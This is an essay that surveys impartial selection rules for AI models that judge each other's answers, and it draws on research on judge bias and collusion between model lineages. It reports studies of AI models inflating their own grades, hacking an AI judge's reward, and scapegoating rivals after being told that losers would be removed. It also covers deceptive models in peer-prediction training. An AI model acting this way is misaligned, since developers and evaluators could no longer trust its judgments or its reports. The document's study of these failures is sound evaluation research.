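Relatives may also support each other's wrong answers without preferring each other's style, because they have learned the same errors. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looks for shared mistakes among 18 models from six families. Models naturally fail together on hard questions, so the audit estimates each model's expected failure rate at each level of difficulty. If two models each fail 10% of questions at one level and their errors are independent, both should fail on 1% of those questions. If both actually fail on 4%, the excess is 3 percentage points. The audit gives more weight to the excess on easy questions, where a shared failure is more surprising.

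Kuai and colleagues also checked whether models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong option more often than that option's popularity among the other models would predict. By one or both measures, they found significant dependence between models in the same family, such as Llama, and between models from different companies, such as GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The audit doesn't establish why, but the models may have learned from the same data, or their developers may have trained them in similar ways.

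The study then used three of the models as judges on other questions. The more errors a judge shared with a candidate, the more it tended to accept that candidate's wrong answers, with correlations of 0.508 and 0.520 for the two measures. On a set of math problems, the correlations were 0.441 and 0.457. The Decoder reports that the researchers who developed CAPA, another measure of shared errors, also found that judges tended to favor models whose mistakes resembled their own.

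The correlations in the audit may partly reflect weak candidates. Kuai and colleagues say that a judge over-endorses a model if the answers it accepts from that model are correct less often than those it accepts from models in general. An unbiased judge can do this when the model gives more wrong answers to begin with, and a weak model also has more errors to share.

Giving less weight to dependent judges barely improved accuracy. A majority vote of the three judges was right 84.7% of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and also accounting for their shared errors raised it to 88.2%. With only three judges, however, there were few alternatives to the dependent ones.

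### How siblings can win an impartial contest

Suppose X1, X2 and X3 belong to one lineage, while Y and Z are unrelated to them and to each other. X2 and X3 vote for X1, X1 votes for X2, and Y and Z vote for each other.

| Model | All votes | Votes from other lineages |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 | 0 |
| X2 | 1 | 0 |
| X3 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 1 |

X1 leads, although no model outside its lineage supports it. The permutation rule doesn't correct this. Over the 120 possible orders, X1 wins 43% of the time and X2 wins 20%, so the lineage wins 63% of contests on its own members' votes. If the three siblings abstained, Y or Z would always win.

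The rule is still impartial in the ordinary sense. X2's vote can't change X2's own 20% chance of winning, but it raises X1's from 25% to 43%. A company that owns both models therefore has an incentive to secure that vote. Training creates the same incentive if a developer rewards a model when any of its versions wins.

Even if a rule ignores votes between relatives, it also has to stop them from helping a candidate by withholding votes from its rivals. Suppose X1, X2 and X3 are relatives. X1 has two votes from outside its lineage, and Y has three, including one each from X2 and X3. If the organizer picks the model with the most outside votes, X2 and X3 can make X1 win by abstaining, which leaves Y with one vote.

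A group-impartial rule does this. It requires that, for every participant *i* and every member *j* of *i*'s lineage, including *i* itself,

*p*(*j*, *G*) = *p*(*j*, *G*′) whenever *G* and *G*′ differ only in the arrows that leave *i*.

The members of a lineage can't change any member's chance of being selected by coordinating their votes, because they could make the same changes one vote at a time, and none of those changes would affect any member's chance.

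### Drawing whole lineages as judges or candidates

The two-group split becomes group-impartial if the organizer tosses one coin for each lineage to make all its members judges or all its members candidates. The rest of the mechanism stays the same, including the random pick when there are no candidates. Relatives are then always on the same side, and only judges' votes for candidates count, so a model's vote can't change its own chances or its relatives' chances. This rule and its guarantee are original to this reference and adapt the argument that Alon and colleagues used for the ordinary split.

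Let *D* be the largest number of votes that any participant receives from other lineages. As before, a participant with *D* such votes is a candidate with probability 1/2, and each of those votes then counts with probability 1/2, because the voter's lineage has its own coin toss. The mechanism therefore guarantees that the winner has, on average, at least *D*/4 votes from other lineages.

Votes from the same lineage may depend on the same coin toss, which doesn't change the average but does affect how much better than 1/4 the rule can do. The ordinary split approaches 1/2 when the leader has many supporters. But if all those supporters belong to one lineage, either all their votes count or none do, so the share can stay at 1/4 however many there are.

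In the five-model example, Y and Z together win 72.5% of the time, and the X lineage wins 27.5%, down from 63%. The siblings now win only in draws where no vote counts.

The permutation rule is harder to adapt. It ignores the provisional winner's vote, so a challenger loses at most one vote. A group-impartial version would have to ignore the votes of the provisional winner's whole lineage, which may include most of the challenger's supporters, so the proof of the 1/2 guarantee would no longer work.

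Rules that select several winners are easier to make group-impartial. Under PeerNomination, a judge's ballot affects only the candidates that judge reviews, so the rule is group-impartial if relatives never review each other and the organizer fixes the assignments and quotas in advance. Exact Dollar Partition is group-impartial if each lineage fits inside one of its groups. A leaderboard that awards grades by fixed thresholds only has to exclude the scores each model receives from itself and its relatives.

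### Friends and enemies

The economists Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025) study a related problem in *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*. An organizer wants to choose one participant who meets a yes-or-no standard, such as needing a cash grant. Every participant knows who qualifies, but the organizer doesn't. Any two participants are friends, enemies or unrelated. Each participant cares first about their own chance of winning, then wants their friends to win and their enemies to lose.

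When the organizer knows all the relationships, it can use only reports from unrelated judges:

1. Each participant reports who qualifies. The organizer ignores what participants report about themselves, their friends and their enemies.
2. A candidate passes if every judge unrelated to it reports that it qualifies.
3. For each candidate *i* that passes, the organizer counts *i* and every other candidate approved by all the judges who are unrelated to both. If the count is *c*, then *i* wins with probability 1/*c*.

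The last step uses only judges unrelated to *i*, because otherwise *i* or its friends could raise *i*'s chance of selection by reporting that its rivals don't qualify. No participant's report affects its own chance or that of any friend or enemy, so honesty is always at least as good as lying. Bloch and colleagues proved that if every two candidates have at least one judge unrelated to both, the rule always selects someone who qualifies, if anyone does.

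With three mutually unrelated lineages, every pair of candidates has a judge unrelated to both, because the pair belongs to at most two lineages and any member of the third can judge them. With only two lineages, a candidate from one and a candidate from the other have no such judge, since every judge is related to one of them.

Suppose A1 and A2 form one lineage, B1 and B2 form the other, and only A1 qualifies. Both B models approve A1, so it passes. But no judge is unrelated to both A1 and B1, or to both A1 and B2, so the rule has no report that excludes B1 or B2 from A1's count. That count is 3, so A1 wins with probability 1/3, and otherwise nobody wins. If a third, unrelated lineage, C1 and C2, joins the contest, its members can report that B1 and B2 don't qualify. The count then falls to 1, and A1 always wins.

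No other rule avoids the problem with two lineages. Bloch and colleagues considered groups of at least four in which a friend's friend is a friend, an enemy's enemy is a friend and an enemy's friend is an enemy. If such a group consists of two unrelated circles of friends, no rule can both ensure that nobody gains by lying and always find someone who qualifies. Three unrelated circles are enough, but two enemy circles count as only one. Two rival companies that want each other's models to lose, together with a neutral third company, therefore count as only two circles, which is too few.

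### When the organizer doesn't know who is related

Bloch and colleagues proved that if the organizer doesn't know the relationships, no rule can achieve both aims in every group of four or more, even if every two candidates have a judge who is unrelated to both. With four participants, the proof compares two situations. In situation P, only participant 1 qualifies, and 1 and 2 are enemies. In situation Q, only participant 4 qualifies, and 3 and 4 are enemies. All other pairs are unrelated.

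If everyone honestly reports P, participant 1 must win. If 1 instead sends the report it would honestly send in Q, it must still win, because otherwise it would gain by lying in Q. If 2 then also switches to its report for Q, this can't lower its enemy 1's chance of winning, or 2 would gain by lying in P. So when 1 and 2 report Q while 3 and 4 report P, the winner must be 1 or 2. The same argument can start with everyone honestly reporting Q, after which 4 and then 3 switch to P. It ends with the same reports, but now the winner must be 3 or 4, which is a contradiction.

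Asking participants to declare their relationships doesn't solve this. The organizer can detect a lie if one model names another as a friend and the other denies it, but Bloch and colleagues note that participants may coordinate their lies. For example, two models from one company could both say they are unrelated.

A rule can still do better than a random choice. One of their rules draws two candidates at random and lets everyone else vote between them. Voters who have the same relationship to both candidates have no reason to lie, while the others support whichever candidate they like better. If each of 12 participants qualifies with probability 1/2, a random choice succeeds half the time. The rule succeeds at least 58% of the time when relationships follow the pattern of friends and enemies above. It can never succeed more than 75% of the time, because both candidates may be unqualified.

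### If judges don't know who qualifies

These results assume that every judge knows the truth, though some may have a reason to hide it. AI judges often don't know which answers are right, and because the rule requires unanimous approval, one mistaken judge can block a good candidate. If 12 models form four lineages of three, each candidate has nine unrelated judges. If each of those judges independently rejects a good candidate 10% of the time, the candidate passes only 39% of the time (0.9⁹).

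Replacing unanimity with a majority would break the proof that the candidates' chances never add up to more than 1. The proof relies on a candidate approved by all its unrelated judges also being approved by any subset of them, but a candidate with majority support can lack a majority within a subset.

The lineage split doesn't need judges who know the truth, but its guarantee is weaker because it secures only a share of the votes. It also lets a judge harm an enemy, which the rule for friends and enemies prevents. The condition on judges is therefore probably the most useful part of the work by Bloch and colleagues for AI contests. Before a contest, an organizer can check whether every pair of candidates has a judge unrelated to both, and can add an outside judge if one is missing.

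### Hidden ancestry

Both the lineage split and the rule for known friends and enemies require the organizer to know which models are related. Model names reveal some relationships, but developers rarely disclose all their training data. If the organizer wrongly treats X3 as unrelated to X1 in the five-model example, X1 gains an outside vote and ties with Y and Z. If the organizer also makes this mistake about X2, X1 leads again.

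Li and colleagues suggest that an outside detector could estimate how closely models are related. Their classifier reached an encouraging 82.4% accuracy, but it had examples from all three students and only had to choose among them. Identifying the teacher of an unfamiliar model, which may have learned from several sources, is harder.

Shared mistakes are another clue that models have a common ancestor, and an organizer can look for them without access to training data. But they aren't proof, because the audit by Kuai and colleagues found shared mistakes between models from competing companies. An organizer that put every pair with shared mistakes in one lineage might group GPT-5, Claude and Gemini together and have no strong model left to judge them.

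Relationships also overlap. A small model may have learned from both GPT and Gemini, which makes it related to both even though they aren't related to each other. To split the candidates by lineage, the organizer has to put all three in one lineage or ignore one of the connections. Requiring every two candidates to share an unrelated judge is more flexible, because the organizer can check each pair separately.

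If the organizer overlooks a relationship, relatives can help each other win, whereas assuming one that doesn't exist discards some useful votes but keeps the rule group-impartial. It therefore makes sense to treat doubtful cases as related as long as enough separate lineages remain. As with any grouping, the organizer should decide this without using the contest's ballots.

### Copies entered to gain votes

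A company can create relatives deliberately by entering several slightly different copies of one model. In an ordinary contest, each copy brings another vote. Under the lineage split, copies can't vote for one another, but they can still help in other ways.

Ties are one way a lineage can gain from having more members. If the organizer picks at random among tied models, each additional tied member gives the lineage another chance to win. In the five-model example, the X lineage wins 27.5% of the time with three members, but would win 33% of the time with ten. The organizer can prevent this by first drawing one of the tied lineages at random, then drawing one of its tied members. The X lineage then wins 21% of the time, no matter how many copies without outside votes it enters. The organizer should use the same two-step draw when every lineage is on the judges' side.

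Copies also give a company more chances to win. If four equally good models compete, three of them from one company, and the judges' errors about each model are independent, that company wins three quarters of the time. The advantage is smaller when the copies give nearly identical answers, because the judges tend to make the same errors about all of them. Allowing only one entry per lineage removes both this advantage and the one from ties.

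A large lineage also has more influence as a judge. It can't help its own members, but it can decide which outsider wins. The organizer can average the ballots within each lineage so that every lineage has one vote. The lineage split is still group-impartial, and its guarantee of a quarter then applies to the averaged votes.

### Agreements between unrelated models

Unrelated models, or the companies behind them, may also agree to support each other. Bloch and colleagues say that earlier work on peer selection assumes participants care only about being selected themselves. This assumption leaves out participants who help an ally.

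No useful rule can be group-impartial for every possible alliance. Such a rule would treat any two models *i* and *j* as a group, so *i*'s vote could never change *j*'s chance of selection. Because this would hold for every pair, the rule would have to ignore all votes. The organizer therefore has to decide in advance which alliances to guard against.

Impartiality even makes such agreements easier to reach. A model that supports a rival in an ordinary vote may reduce its own chance of winning, but under an impartial rule its vote doesn't affect that chance, so it may trade its vote for a small favor.

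A public draw before the vote makes trades within one contest pointless. Under the two-group split, a judge can help a candidate, but the candidate can't return the favor because its vote doesn't count. Under the permutation rule, a vote can count only if the voter comes before the candidate in the order, so two models can't both benefit from each other's votes. If the draw comes after the vote, either model's vote might still help the other, so a trade is worthwhile for both. A public draw before the vote doesn't prevent payments outside the contest or favors that one model returns in a later round, when the draw may put it on the other side.

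## What an impartial rule corrects and what bias it leaves in place

An impartial rule limits what a judge can gain from its report, but it doesn't change what the judge prefers. How much favoritism it removes depends on where the favoritism comes from.

### Three kinds of favoritism

A judge can vote for its own answer, mark rivals down so that it wins, or sincerely prefer text that resembles its own.

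| Favoritism | If the highest average score wins | Under an impartial rule |
|---|---|---|
| Voting for itself | Raises its own chance if self-scores count | Has no effect on its own chance |
| Marking rivals down to win | Raises its own chance | Can't raise its own chance, but can change which rival wins |
| Sincerely preferring text like its own | Helps the judge and rivals that write like it | Still helps rivals that write like it |

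The first row applies whether a judge favors its own answer in order to win or because it rates that answer best. In either case, the self-preference measured earlier, which reached about three places in a ranking of eight, can't help the judge win under an impartial rule.

An impartial rule prevents a judge from improving its own chance of winning by marking a rival down, so it changes scores only if the judge was marking rivals down for that reason. A judge that marks a rival down only for its writing style gives the same score under any rule.

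### When every judge likes the same style

Suppose five unrelated models answer a medical question. A answers correctly in one sentence. B gives a wrong answer in a confident, well-organized page, and C makes the same mistake in a slightly shorter answer. All five models prefer long answers, so A, C, D and E vote for B, and B votes for C.

Under the permutation rule, B wins unless it comes first in the random order, in which case C wins. B therefore wins 80% of the time, C wins 20%, and A, the only model with the right answer, never wins. The winner averages 3.4 votes out of a possible 4, well above the rule's guarantee.

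Judges make errors even when they have nothing to gain. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six AI judges rate answers from 1 to 5. The judges gave correct answers a 4 or 5 only 73.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% when they could see the benchmark's correct answer. Showing judges what others had said about the question also changed how they rated the same answer; some judges rated it higher and others lower.

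### Where a model's incentive comes from

A language model has no stake in a contest unless something gives it one. For example, the model might be told in its instructions that losers will be shut down. Training can create a stake more systematically, if the developer rewards the model whenever it is selected.

The following argument is original to this reference. Suppose a model writes an answer and then submits a ballot *v*, while the other models submit ballots *V*. The first model receives a reward of 1 if it wins and 0 otherwise, so with the answers fixed, its expected reward is its probability of winning, *p*(*v*, *V*). Under an impartial rule, this probability depends only on *V*.

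A basic method of reinforcement learning, called REINFORCE, makes each choice more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. If π(*v*) is the probability that the model submits ballot *v*, the average push on its voting habits is

Σ *p*(*v*, *V*) · ∇π(*v*),

where the sum runs over all possible ballots and ∇ is the rate of change as training adjusts the model's parameters. Under an impartial rule, *p* is the same for every ballot, so it can move outside the sum. What remains is the rate of change of Σ π(*v*). These probabilities always add up to 1, so that rate is 0, and so is the average push.

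For example, suppose a model marks down its strongest rival with probability *q*. If the highest average score wins, the model might win 50% of the time when it does this and 30% when it doesn't. Its expected reward is 0.3 + 0.2*q*, so training increases *q*. Under an impartial rule, it might win 40% of the time either way. Its expected reward is 0.4 for every *q*, so training on this reward doesn't systematically raise or lower *q*.

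Even when the reward has no average effect on a model's ballots, they can still drift at random. A model that happens to mark down a rival and then wins becomes slightly more likely to mark down rivals again. These chance updates cancel out on average, but they can shift a model's ballots during a short training run, and the reward won't move them back toward honesty. Because the same parameters produce both answers and ballots, training on answers can also change how a model judges. A model that learns to write long answers because they win may come to prefer long answers from others.

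### Where the argument fails

The argument can fail if judges share weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior. Suppose two copies of a model compete and can vote for each other. If the developer credits each ballot only with the reward of the copy that cast it, the average push is still zero. But if the developer adds up the copies' rewards, or keeps whichever version of the weights wins most often, training favors versions whose copies support each other. Rewarding a model for a relative's success has the same effect. The argument holds again under a group-impartial rule that treats the copies or relatives as one group.

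Repeated rounds can give a model another reason to rank its rivals dishonestly. Suppose the winner of each round receives extra training before the next one. A model might have a 20% chance of winning the next round if a strong rival wins this one, but 30% if a weak rival does. Although its ballot can't affect its own chance in the current round, it can influence which rival wins, and so its own chance in the next round. If the developer rewards ballots for wins in later rounds, the model gains by marking down the strong rival. The developer can avoid this by crediting each ballot only with the prize from its own round.

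The reward also has to depend only on whether the model wins. If a developer rewards a model for how far its chance of winning exceeds its rivals' chances, the model can gain by lowering theirs, even under an impartial rule.

### A test with models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) ran the closest experiment to this argument. They trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to perform a task and then grade their own work from 0 to 1. In one version, the grade was the reward. In the other, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality. Training adjusted both the answers and the grades in each version. The second version resembles an impartial contest because the model's grade can't change its reward.

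Africa and Ting calculated grade inflation by subtracting measured quality from the average self-grade. When models summarized news articles, inflation was about 0.92 if the self-grade set the reward and 0.55 if it didn't. When they classified film reviews as positive or negative, inflation was about 0.20 if the self-grade set the reward and close to zero or negative if it didn't. Models that set their own reward also had less reason to do the task well. The quality of Llama's summaries was about 0.05 when it set its own reward, compared with 0.20 when the reward came from outside.

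The inflation of 0.55 can't come from an incentive to inflate, because the grades had no effect on the reward. But the figure probably overstates the models' overconfidence, because the quality measure, ROUGE, counts words shared with a reference summary, and even good summaries rarely score close to 1.

The experiment supports the training argument, but it involved no rivals or votes and used two small models. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, if it understood that they could influence something else, such as whether the developer deploys it.

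### Do language models misreport when it pays?

Most of the evidence comes from matching markets, in which a rule assigns applicants to jobs or schools based on the rankings they submit. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) registered their hypotheses before collecting data, then had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash act for five applicants competing for five places. Each applicant received a true ranking of the places and knew everyone else's, but could submit a ranking that differed from its true one.

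| Rule | How it assigns places | Can a false ranking help? | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Applicants choose in random order | No | 99–100% |
| Deferred acceptance | Schools hold applicants provisionally until nobody has a better offer to seek | No | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Drops some priority claims to give applicants better places | Sometimes | 87% |
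| Top trading cycles | Applicants trade their priorities at different schools | No | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini |
| Boston rule | Schools make final decisions in each round | Often | Lowest of the five |

The figures for the two kinds of deferred acceptance are averages over the two sets of preferences for which human results were available. People submitted honest rankings about 55% of the time under ordinary deferred acceptance and 70% under the adjusted version. The models were more honest than people under both rules, but unlike people, they were more honest under ordinary deferred acceptance, the rule that makes lying pointless.

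The Boston rule gives applicants a reason to lie. An applicant who lists a popular school first and is rejected may find that the second choice is already full, so it can be safer to list a less popular school first. Hoshino and colleagues found that the models often misreported under this rule, and that those that did often got a better place than they would have if everyone had been honest. Under the adjusted version of deferred acceptance, lies often backfired. Gemini also lied under top trading cycles, where lying can't help. These results suggest that the models respond to incentives but also make mistakes.

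The high rates of honesty may not carry over to impartial selection. Applicants benefit from honesty under deferred acceptance because a false ranking can leave them with a worse place, whereas a false vote under an impartial rule does not hurt the voter's own chances. The models also sometimes named the matching rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither. They may know less about selection rules, which are less famous.

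A model can report falsely by mistake, so a false report isn't proof of strategy. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested four older models in an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is always best. For items worth between $0 and $49, all four models bid too low on average, by as much as $5.30 for Gemma 3. When the price instead rose step by step and each model only had to decide whether to stay in, Gemma's average error fell to $0.30.

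Zhu and colleagues also tested deferred acceptance. The models put 4.2% of pairs in the wrong order on average, but only 0.2% after reading a brief explanation of why honesty was safe. Asking them to consider what other participants believed made their choices worse overall. The organizer of an impartial contest could tell judges that their scores can't affect their own chances. This would take little effort, but its effect on AI judges is unknown.

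In the auctions, changes that improved the models' bids didn't bring a matching improvement in their stated plans. An organizer therefore shouldn't rely on a model's explanation to tell whether a low score was a tactic or a mistake.

### Votes between models that can be eliminated

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, come closest to testing AI judges with something at stake. They told four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) that only one could win and that losers would be removed from the platform. In one version, the models voted on whose proposal was worst, and the group eliminated models over successive rounds.

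Another language model scored the text of each vote for scapegoating, which Ma and colleagues define as rating opponents down to protect oneself. The average score rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third in persuasive essay contests, and from 0.04 to 0.48 in research proposal contests. Openly stated desire to win increased even more.

The votes look less strategic. A model trying to improve its chances would vote against its strongest rival, but the models usually voted out Claude Opus 4 first and Grok 4 second. This matched the models' order on a public leaderboard based on human votes. In the research contests, Claude lost in the first round every time. The models may have used more competitive language while still voting for the proposal they thought was worst.

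The experiment can't settle the question because it has no comparison in which the same models judge the same proposals with nothing at stake. Scapegoating could also have increased because the later rounds had fewer and stronger contestants. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have made this comparison or tested whether an impartial rule changes how models vote.

Such a study could keep a set of answers fixed and have each model judge them three times: as an outsider, as a contestant when the highest average wins, and as a contestant under an impartial rule that the instructions explain. If scores for strong rivals fell only in the second case, this would be evidence that the models were scoring strategically. Errors that appeared in all three cases would be sincere, and an impartial rule would not correct them.

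### Hiding or rewriting the author's style

If the judges themselves are biased, a developer can try changing the text they are shown. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had models answer multiple-choice questions about long texts, explain their answers and then choose between their own answer and another model's. Before each model judged, an outside model replaced two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms. Human raters found no difference in quality between the original and altered explanations.

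The change made judges less likely to favor their own wrong answers over correct ones. For four of the judges, accuracy in these cases rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Mistral Small improved the most, from 26.8% to 33.5%, but still chose its own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. When Mahbub and Feng also counted cases in which the judge's own answer was right, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three, with the largest drop, 2.8 points, for DeepSeek-V3.

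Mahbub and Feng tried a more thorough disguise, in which each judge paraphrased its rival's answer so that both answers would sound like its own. Self-preference increased, apparently because the judge could no longer choose by style and instead chose the answer it agreed with. No disguise can remove this kind of bias, because a judge that rates its own wrong answer as correct will also favor the same answer from a rival.

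An impartial rule already keeps a judge's preference for its own answer from affecting the result, so rewriting answers is mainly useful for reducing bias in how judges rate other models' answers. In the earlier experiment on teachers and students, neutralizing the answers' style roughly halved the measured bias toward students. However, rewriting can also remove differences in clarity that a judge should reward.

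### Correcting scores and retraining judges

A developer can instead correct the judgments afterwards. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from Elo ratings based on pairwise comparisons. A small neural network uses the similarity of the two answers to each other and to the judge's own answer to set how much each comparison changes the ratings, and to soften the judge's verdict from a win or loss to a probability. The network is trained without human labels to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all judges.

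Zhang and colleagues tested UDA with ten models that judged one another. On 100 new questions, UDA reduced the spread of ratings between judges by 63.4% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.651 to 0.812. Judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average that other judges gave them before the correction, and from 15% below to 4% above it afterwards.

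However, the plain average of the uncorrected judges' ratings correlated at 0.89 with human ratings, which was higher than the average corrected judge's correlation, so a developer who already has all ten sets of judgments may do better to average them. Agreement among judges is also a poor measure of accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed even more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510. They acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, UDA may reinforce it.

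UDA is not impartial if it learns from the contest it corrects, because a model's votes then affect how UDA adjusts the other models' votes. A developer could instead train the correction on an earlier contest with different models, keep it unchanged, and apply an impartial rule to the corrected votes.

*Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Genii, which retrains the judges themselves. One model acts as a server that polls the others, and training moves their judgments toward consistency within the group. Liu and colleagues report that this produced better judges than training on human-labeled judgments, even when a weaker model acted as the server. They also found that asking judges to identify and correct their own bias could make them less accurate, because weaker models failed to recognize it.

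Genii requires extra computation and shares UDA's basic weakness, which is that consistency can spread an error as easily as a correct judgment. If the judges also compete, training them toward consistency may make their errors more alike, which would reduce the benefit of having many judges.

The simplest remedy is to discard self-judgments, as Mahbub and Feng recommend. This takes almost no effort, but a judge can still mark rivals down. In Agents-as-Peers, Margalit and colleagues found that visible names, the order of the answers and the strictness of individual judges also affected scores.

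### Rewarding judges for informative reports

Unlike these methods, peer prediction gives a judge a reason to read its rivals' answers carefully. It rewards a judge when its report helps an outside expert model predict what other participants will report. A judge that gives every answer a 5 gets no reward because its reports don't change the expert's predictions.

The training experiment by Qiu and colleagues rewarded answers to questions, not judgments of rivals. It used four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of which was instructed to deceive, and 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. The rewards were computed without the correct answers. Peer prediction with a 0.135-billion-parameter expert restored more truthfulness than training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters.

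Peer prediction worked better when the participants were much larger than the expert. An ordinary AI judge did worse than random guessing at identifying honest answers when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked well with a 100-fold gap. Adding participants also helped. On about 37,000 questions, peer prediction with two participants took 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 hours for an ordinary judge.

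Peer prediction and impartial selection could work well together. Suppose a model receives 1 for winning, plus λ times its peer-prediction reward. If the highest average score wins, a false report might raise the model's chance of winning by 0.2 but lower its average peer-prediction reward by 0.05. The model then does better by reporting honestly only if λ is greater than 4. The National Science Foundation's bonus for reviewers had the same problem. Under an impartial rule, a false report can't raise the model's chance of winning, so any positive λ is enough to make the more informative report the better choice. This works only if the developer keeps the peer-prediction rewards out of the selection, because otherwise a model's chance of winning would again depend on its own report.

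### How shared errors defeat peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards whatever helps to predict other reports, which may not be the truth. Suppose judges choose between two answers, and any two judges' honest opinions agree 70% of the time. If the expert initially gives each answer an even chance, an honest judge's average reward is

0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.08.

If all judges instead name the longer answer, each report lets the expert predict the others perfectly, and the reward is log(1/0.5) ≈ 0.69, more than eight times as much. The expert can prevent this if it knows that judges will choose the longer answer, because their reports then add no information and earn nothing.

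This is consistent with the theorem that no equilibrium gives a higher payoff than honesty. The theorem assumes each participant has one private answer, which it can either report or distort. It doesn't cover judges that ignore their own opinions and follow a cue they can all see. Qiu and colleagues also note that their theorems don't cover collusion.

The method can penalize a judge for being right even when everyone is honest. Suppose most judges sincerely prefer a wrong answer, and the expert gives an 80% chance that another judge will choose it. One judge spots the mistake and votes for the correct answer, which lowers the expert's estimate to 60%. If the other judge chooses the wrong answer, the first judge's reward is log(0.6/0.8), or about −0.29.

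Qiu and colleagues offer a partial solution to this problem. A participant that solves a tricky question can often tell where others will go wrong, so its answer may help the expert predict their mistakes. A written answer that explains the likely mistake could plausibly do this, but a bare vote or a score from 1 to 10 carries too little information. A developer who wants to reward judges this way should therefore collect their reasons as well as their votes.

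## Debaters and self-improving systems

Impartial rules depend on participants who can judge a contest without affecting their own chances. Debates and self-improving systems may have no such participants, because a debate can have as few as two participants, and every judge in a self-improving system may be a copy or descendant of the model it judges.

### Two debaters who judge each other

Suppose A and B argue for different answers, then each reports who should win, and nobody else judges. If one of them must always win, an impartial rule can't use these reports. A debater's report can't change its own chance of winning, and the two chances add up to 1, so the report can't change the other debater's chance either. An impartial rule can't produce a useful ranking of two models for the same reason. This derivation is original to this reference, as are the two below that extend it to lineages.

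Allowing the debate to end without a winner helps a little. The organizer can toss a coin to choose one debater as the judge, and the other wins only if the judge concedes. If A is right and both are honest, A wins half the time and otherwise nobody wins. No impartial rule that treats the two alike can do better, because conceding can't change a debater's own chance of winning, and when both concede, their equal chances can't add up to more than 1.

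Suppose several models from lineage X compete with several from lineage Y under a group-impartial rule, so that a model's report can't affect its own chances or its relatives'. The total chance that some X model wins depends only on reports from Y, and the total for Y depends only on reports from X. If there must be a winner, the totals add up to 1, so both are constant. The votes can still decide which member of a lineage wins. For example, the organizer could toss a coin between the lineages and let the losing lineage choose a winner from the other. But the rule can't use the votes to favor the more deserving lineage. This limit would apply to the GPT-4o and Claude models in *LLMs Judge Themselves*.

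A contest between two lineages therefore needs an unrelated judge. That judge alone has to decide between them, because whatever its verdict, the two totals still add up to 1 and the competitors' reports can't change them. The competitors can influence the result only through the arguments they present to the judge.

### Debate before a separate judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate of this kind in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Each debater has an incentive to attack the other, which impartial rules would remove. Debate keeps this incentive because a debater may expose a flaw that the judge would have missed.

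Experiments on debate have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early tests in which short debates about a text failed to make judges more accurate. Debate worked better when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

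In one set of experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words. The debates covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and roughly half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. The judges chose the right answer 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI consultant argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

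AI judges benefited less consistently. When the researchers didn't give them a prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Panels of AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy. In panels of identical models that discussed their verdicts, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. This pattern reversed in panels of different models.

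*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for such differences, based on code and logic problems that a program can check. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In two pairings of critic and judge, neither condition held and debate made no difference. Those judges checked answers much less often once they had a critique to read. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

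### What debaters learn when the judge rewards them

Training is a harder test, because debaters can learn what persuades a particular judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math problems. The model played both a solver, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which argued against it. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. It voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes accepted the answer, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

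When the solver trained without a critic, the judge's approval rose while the solver's accuracy fell. The solver had learned to add text that imitated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers included such text. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and at 74.7% with one, and with a critic it stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3% accuracy.

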